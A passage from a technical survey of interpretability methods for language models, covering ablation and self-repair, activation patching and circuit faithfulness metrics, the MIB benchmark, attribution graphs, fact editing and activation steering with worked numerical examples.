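- The effects were additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of each subset almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).
- The effects transferred. Subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings, and the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

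Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% at most. This was true whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that the neurons held information about Paris or Stockholm.

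Yavuz's method of selecting neurons makes this outcome more likely, because zero is far from the normal value of a neuron with a large constant activation. The neurons may still carry information that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. Testing that would require replacement values from prompts in a different format. The experiment also used one small model and a single random group per question. In a second study, on two-step questions, replacement values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

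### When removal changes nothing

A component can matter even if removing it alone has no effect, as with the neurons behind the "an" rule. Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), with a = 5 and b = 4. Setting a to zero lowers the output only from 5 to 4, although a supplied the full 5. Setting b to zero changes nothing, so b looks the same as a component with no connection to the output. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 5, while the separate losses add up to 1.

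Wang and colleagues found this kind of backup in GPT-2 small. They had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun to supply the name, and four of these closely resembled name movers even before the ablation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the hand-over on the same task in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To check that the backups were responsible for the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin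 by a further 0.57.

They also prove that b's problem in the max example is general. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those measurements can separate them. They instead remove the main components first, then look for components whose ablation effect has grown. With a gone, removing b lowers the output by 4, while removing an irrelevant component still has no effect. For GPT-2's backup heads, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But it requires knowing the main components in advance, and its scores correlated only weakly with measured repair across a wider set of mechanisms (average rank correlation of 0.12).

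Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. In *The Hydra Effect*, they ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's activations with activations from other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the model's top-scoring answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. For middle-layer ablations, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

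### Self-repair in individual heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for this kind of self-repair in single attention heads on general training text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of its effect on the logit that bypasses later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

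Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because the most important components still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any component changing its behaviour. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

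change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the final LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after, is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling restores 0.19 of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. More of the effect is restored by a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3.

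Two papers from late 2026 examine how the compensation builds up. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the text. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped suppressing them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on in an emergency at all. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. Let a component's activation be a on the original statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. Replacing it with v amounts to giving it a dose of

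λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the opposite value. If a = 3 for true and a′ = 1 for false, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which supplies an exaggerated signal for "false" rather than removing the signal for "true".

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal from one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's verdict, and measured how much later components contributed. Contributions changed roughly linearly as the strength went from 1 to −1, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat until the signal was nearly gone. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed harder for the correct verdict, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven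 of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true/false task.

If this is right, "backup" is a misleading name for these heads, because they respond to the name movers' signal all the time. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 compares only two conditions, so it is compatible with either a gradual response or a switch. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response, which fits a gradual response better. But the evidence that this response follows a straight line comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the amounts of removal tested don't rule out other smooth curves. On either account, ablation understates how much the removed component was contributing.

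### When removal breaks too much

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm. *Deletion* removes the information that the component carried about the input, and only this effect measures what the component was contributing. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never arose in training.

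To separate them, Li and Janson searched for the constant value a\* that does the least damage:

a\* = the value v that minimises the average of L(M(x; v), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's output and L measures how far apart two outputs are. Like zero, a\* contains no information about the input, so any damage from zero beyond the damage from a\* must be spoofing. This also applies to a random replacement chosen independently of the input, since its average damage can't be lower than that of the best single value.

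On GPT-2 small's name task, for the median component, a\* did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage that all three methods detect. Resampling probably does more damage than mean ablation here because it can insert the wrong name. But a\* isn't the right choice for every question. It would give the constant neuron, or LLaMA2's four giant activations, a score near zero, although the model depends on their presence.

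Resampling can still cause the second kind of spoofing, even though the component takes the replacement value on some real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose two neurons' normal activations, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The two values never occur together normally, although each occurs separately. Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations exist for any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

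Pushing activations outside their normal range does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if the unusual state triggers pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the component's function, and may even change in the way the researcher predicted.

Zero ablation is the riskiest method here, partly because it changes the size of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had supported that token. No attention or MLP layer came after the head, so only the rescaling of the residual stream could have caused the rise. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed. The choice of ablation method also affects which components researchers call important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific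 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance on a task.

### Controls

**Removing random components of the same number and type** measures how much damage comes from removing anything at all, like the random deletions in BERT. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested sets of components that automated methods had selected as important for a task. They compared each set with a random one from the rest of the model, containing the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing the selected set reduced accuracy more. Yavuz's neurons also passed a test like this, so passing doesn't show whether a component carries information or only supplies a constant.

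Matching the number of components may also not be enough. Sun and colleagues zeroed four activations of typical size as a comparison and saw no loss, but those activations were already close to zero, so zeroing them changed very little. For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far removing them shifted the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads, which suggests that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

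Replacement values can be matched for content. If a neuron is supposed to represent Paris, its replacement value should come from a prompt that differs only in the city. Everything the prompts share then stays in place, including constants and the question format. This control exposed Yavuz's neurons. It works well for tasks built from templates, but Li and Janson note that a matching prompt may be hard or impossible to construct for more general behaviours.

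Removing a component can hurt a task more than removing random ones simply because every task needs that component. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by removing the set of components identified for it with the average loss from removing the other tasks' sets. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. The sets overlapped heavily, largely because they contained many of the same MLP blocks. Two of the tasks were easier and harder versions of the same science test, so some overlap was reasonable, but tasks with nothing obvious in common also shared most of their components.

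Individual neurons gave a different result. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But few of these neurons were important across most examples of the task. At the 10% selection level, neurons selected in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example, compared with roughly 80% to 90% for heads and MLP blocks.

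## Activation patching and the scoring of circuits

Activation patching relies on matched replacement values, like those that revealed Yavuz's constant neurons. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies activations from one run into the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations between them shows which components handle the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the first prompt would show which components handle the language. Patching does not reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts.

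### Two directions of patching

Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. In *denoising*, researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt but give one component its activation from the clean run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the clean answer. In *noising*, they run the model on the clean prompt but give one component its activation from the corrupted run. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the clean activation was necessary for that answer.

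A common score for denoising is the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Here LD is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

The two directions can pick out different components. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends on them through a logic gate. Patching only A gives:

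| Patch | Output = A AND B | Output = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, which restores the output |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | 0 AND 1 = 0, which breaks the output | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes |

When inputs are patched one at a time, denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate because the other input is still corrupted, and noising misses both inputs of an OR gate because the other input still works. Backup heads behave like the inputs of an OR gate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the same pairing in its text, but one of its figure captions swaps the directions.

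Denoising can also restore a model's behavior without identifying the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Noising would also find the head.

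An ordinary patch can affect every later component. If patching component A changes the output, A may act through a later component B, or A may act directly while B amplifies its signal. *Path patching* distinguishes these cases by sending the new value only to chosen receivers, while the rest of the network receives the old one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this kind of search with an algorithm that starts at the output, tests each incoming connection, keeps those that matter and repeats the process from their sources.

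### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model scores the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. For corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues used the same three-name sentences as in their mean ablations.

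They worked backwards from the output. Patching each head's direct path to the logits revealed the name movers, patching the paths into the name movers revealed the heads that guide them, and so on. The result was 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where its heads attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
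| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
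| Negative name movers | Like name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles separately. If name movers copy whatever they attend to, they should copy any name. The researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five at least 95% of the time for each name mover and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

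If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the account holds, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" to such a passage raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John instead left it at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit. They also didn't work out what the MLP layers do, although the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first is removed.

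### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and K a set of components to remove from C, leaving C∖K. F(C) is the average margin between the two names when every head outside C is set to its mean activation. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every K within C |
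| Minimality | For every component v in C, there is some K, not containing v, for which \|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)\| is large |

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one alone produces the full margin of 4. The proposed circuit, C₁, is perfectly faithful, since F(M) and F(C₁) are both 4. But removing K = C₁ from the model leaves C₂, which still produces a margin of 4, while removing K from C₁ leaves nothing, so the margin is 0. The difference of 4 shows that C₁ is incomplete.

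The circuit that combines C₁ and C₂ is complete, and the minimality test allows for its redundancy. Removing an essential part v of C₁ has no effect while C₂ still works, but if the researcher removes C₂ first, removing v lowers the margin from 4 to 0, so v counts as a real part.

The indirect-object circuit had a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. It passed the minimality test, since removing any of its heads changed the margin by at least 1% of the model's margin for some choice of K. The completeness results were mixed. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a worst-case search found sets whose removal left the margins of the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit omits something that the model can use.

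Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. The simpler circuit's margin was only 0.1 from the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but it did much worse on the easier completeness tests. Anyone choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit. This error is easy to make when a model has negative components, because leaving them out can offset the loss of helpful ones. If a model's helpful heads add 6 to the margin and its negative heads subtract 3, the total is 3, and a circuit with half the helpful heads and none of the negative ones has the same total.

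*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several candidate circuits scored perfectly when the researchers patched the circuit itself in both directions. Only patching the rest of the network singled out one set of components, but circuits that connected those components differently still received the same score.

### How experimental choices change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector. When they restored MLP activations in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, the effect with noise had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with word replacement.

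They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean indirect-object sentences, name-mover heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. After word replacement, these heads attended to the other name just as selectively, but after noise they attended to both names almost equally (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered about half of the logit difference after noise and all of it after word replacement.

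The choice of which word to change also affects the results. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every method.

Some metrics can't detect negative components. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative heads meant lowering the correct name's probability by about 0.027. But corruption had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so a negative head could qualify only by removing nearly all of what was left. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used logit difference instead. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that damages the model in general can lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like an improvement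 in logit difference, so they recommend checking the two logits separately.

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit also depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit's description. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which cuts connections at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

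The score also depends on whether researchers average the margins before dividing the circuit's by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging the margins first gives a score of 100%. But the circuit recovers 200% on the first prompt and 80% on the second, so averaging the percentages gives 140%. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit with a good average score can still behave quite differently from the model on some prompts.

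Some of these choices also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but patching from another input preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on such models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was based on the same kind of ablation as the search.

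The prompts also define the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by how much each mattered for adding numbers of different lengths. The rankings fell into about five groups, depending on which number was longer and by how much. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. "The addition circuit" may therefore be an average over several partly different circuits.

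### Testing circuits against an ideal

A score of 87% doesn't say whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
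- *Minimality:* removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing most irrelevant ones. To estimate the damage from irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the indirect-object circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a year later than a given one, failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the year circuit hardly changed their faithfulness.

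Failing minimality doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result. They tested heads and could remove other heads first to expose redundancy. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, which makes any backup look unnecessary. The failed circuits were also much better than chance. The indirect-object circuit, for example, was more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real departures.

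*MechRL* (2026) describes similar checks for circuits found by reinforcement learning. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of equal size should be unfaithful. The paper also checks how many components match published circuits, but this check is only as reliable as the published circuit, and the indirect-object circuit is known to be incomplete.

### Benchmark scores

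Because research groups tested circuits in different ways, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with fixed prompts, corruptions and metrics. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It defines faithfulness as

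f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, but f can be higher. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a score of 3.48 and another with 0.07.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, calculated over circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, so it is higher when circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so any mismatch between circuit and model increases it. A circuit with f = 1.5 improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. CMD is the more relevant measure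 for explaining what the model does.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each connection, all at once. Its CMD ranged from almost 0 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Patching each connection separately gives exact effects but didn't always produce better circuits. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

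A low CMD didn't guarantee that a method found the right connections either. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known indirect-object circuit. Attribution patching with mean activations identified the circuit's connections better than the method that ranked first overall (0.78 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance), despite a worse CMD on most of the language-model tasks. This result comes from a single artificial model, which isn't enough to establish a general pattern.

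Later entries brought modest improvements. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining several methods raised CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1, so this gain doesn't mean a closer match. Among other changes, another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), reports a typical CMD improvement from 0.0308 to 0.0294, and slightly worse results in two of six settings.

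*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) questions whether better scores mean better explanations. It describes circuits with 5% of the connections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit for arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on indirect objects, which suggests that the tasks use largely different connections. A circuit of the same size found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on indirect objects. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism.

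Geng and colleagues found that the circuit that behaves less like the model often gets the higher faithfulness score, and they also looked for a cause. They replaced parts of published circuits with outside parts, keeping the size the same. For the GPT-2 circuit that chooses a later year, the worse of two circuits got the higher score in 4.4% of pairs when activations outside the circuit came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. Some of this difference is expected, because the test of behaviour also used activations from other prompts. The researchers then selected 100 persistent errors of this kind from their experiments. Restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected the ranking in 96 of them, which is more direct evidence that the artificial activations outside the circuit contribute to the problem.

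Faithfulness also doesn't show what each component in the circuit does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 circuits with known functions and asked them to explain the components. The best agent picked the correct role from five general options for 79% of components, but the highest average score for detailed descriptions was only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted the observations, and most of their failures occurred when they designed or ran the tests. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because the agents might remember the published answer.

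### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are coarse, since one layer can do many jobs. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses features instead. Researchers train a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers from their inputs using a small number of active features. They then build a replacement model by substituting these features for the MLPs.

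For a single prompt, they fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the features affect one another linearly. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

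where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths from s to t. If aₛ = 2 and w = 0.5, s contributes 1 to the input of t. The attribution graph consists of the strongest such edges between the prompt and the answer.

The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly, so this match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Without the error terms and the fixed attention weights, the two models' most likely next tokens matched only about half the time. An edge is therefore primarily a claim about the replacement model, which may reach the same MLP outputs as the original by different steps. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

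Researchers have to intervene in the original model before they can claim that an edge holds there. Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result supports the Texas step, but not the many other edges in the graph that nobody has tested this way.

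### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used denoising with random noise to trace where a model stores facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. They found the strongest effects in middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. They then developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. Its success seemed to support the tracing result, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

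Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They edited facts at different layers and found that the success of each edit was essentially unrelated to the effect of patching at the same layer. Edits often worked well in layers where patching had little effect. In one of several variants of the editing task, patching effects did relate to success, but which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

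The tracing result was also less precise than it looked. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at once, and Zhang and Nanda found that this produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak.

Tracing may still be right about which activations carry the fact on ordinary prompts, despite Hase and colleagues' result. Patching restores information that the model already computes, whereas an edit writes new weights that only have to override that information at some point before the output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer.

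## Steering: changing behaviour by editing activations

In steering, researchers change a model's activations to values they choose, usually to make the model mention a topic or adopt a style. Activation patching instead copies in values that the model produced on another prompt. If adding a "formality" vector makes the output formal, that alone doesn't show that the model represents formality with that vector.

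### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Steering replaces an activation vector h, usually from the residual stream, with

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. A common choice for v is the difference of means:

v = (average h on examples with the property) − (average h on examples without it)

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) contrast formal prompts, such as a request for a professional email about quarterly results, with informal ones, such as a request to text a friend about the same thing. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) on formal prompts and (1, 2) on informal ones. The steering vector v is the difference, (3, −1). Adding v once to the informal average gives the formal average. Adding it five times gives (16, −3), which is far from both averages.

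Researchers can also steer with an SAE by *clamping* a feature at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation x, set the feature's activation z to the chosen value c, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

x̃ = x + (c − z)d

where d is the feature's dictionary vector. Clamping is therefore steering along d by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. In a well-known Anthropic example, researchers clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

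*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes steering as a causality test for probes: if moving activations along a probe's direction consistently changes the behaviour, this is evidence that the representation influences it. A successful edit shows that moving the activations is enough to change the output at that strength and on those prompts. But the model may not need the direction, and the smaller variations that occur along it in ordinary text may have no effect.

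### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it, but steering depends on how the feature affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They first normalise the feature's dictionary vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and list the 20 tokens the feature promotes most.

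- The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.
- The *output score* measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model predict a token on the list. The researchers run the prompt "In my experience," with the feature greatly amplified and take the highest-ranked listed token. They multiply its probability by (1 − rank / vocabulary size), then subtract the same quantity for the unedited model.

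One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on "primary" and its list consisted of versions of that word. Its output score was almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of versions of "hair". Steering with it at moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while high strength produced only "hair hair hair".

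Steering with the "primary" feature does not make the model say "primary", but the feature's label may still be right. If activating the feature affects later layers as though "primary" had just appeared, "school" is a sensible continuation. A steering test that checks only for the labelled word would then reject an accurate description of what the feature detects.

In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, Arad and colleagues found high input scores mainly in the first half of the network and high output scores mainly in the last third. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The average number of listed tokens in each steered text was 0.5 to 0.6 before this filtering and rose by around 0.4 after it. Some of this increase is a result of the method itself, because the output score and the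 measure of success use the same list of tokens.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for failures in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Many features did work. Strengthening one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others behaved less predictably:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Result |
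|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Coffee at strength 5, tea at strengths 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |
| Coffee (layer 29) | A sentence about lowering something at a funeral | When suppressed, "casket" and similar words replaced "coffin" |

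The last result contradicts the label, but it is consistent with the feature's activation on "coffin". Both suggest that the feature responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink. Two other features with the same label, "references to coffee", had different effects when Ronge and colleagues steered with them.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering fails. Each is a single short continuation with one random seed, so the change from baseball to soccer may come from a small disturbance to a random choice rather than from anything the feature represents.

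### The AxBench dispute

Larger comparisons have produced conflicting verdicts on SAE steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested it against other methods on 500 concepts per layer in two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

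score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, while a zero on any of the three gives an overall score of zero. This penalises a method that forces the concept into the text but makes the text unreadable.

Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE tests on the 9-billion-parameter model, with and without their output-score filter. Of the methods in the table, LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering vector from labelled examples.

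| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

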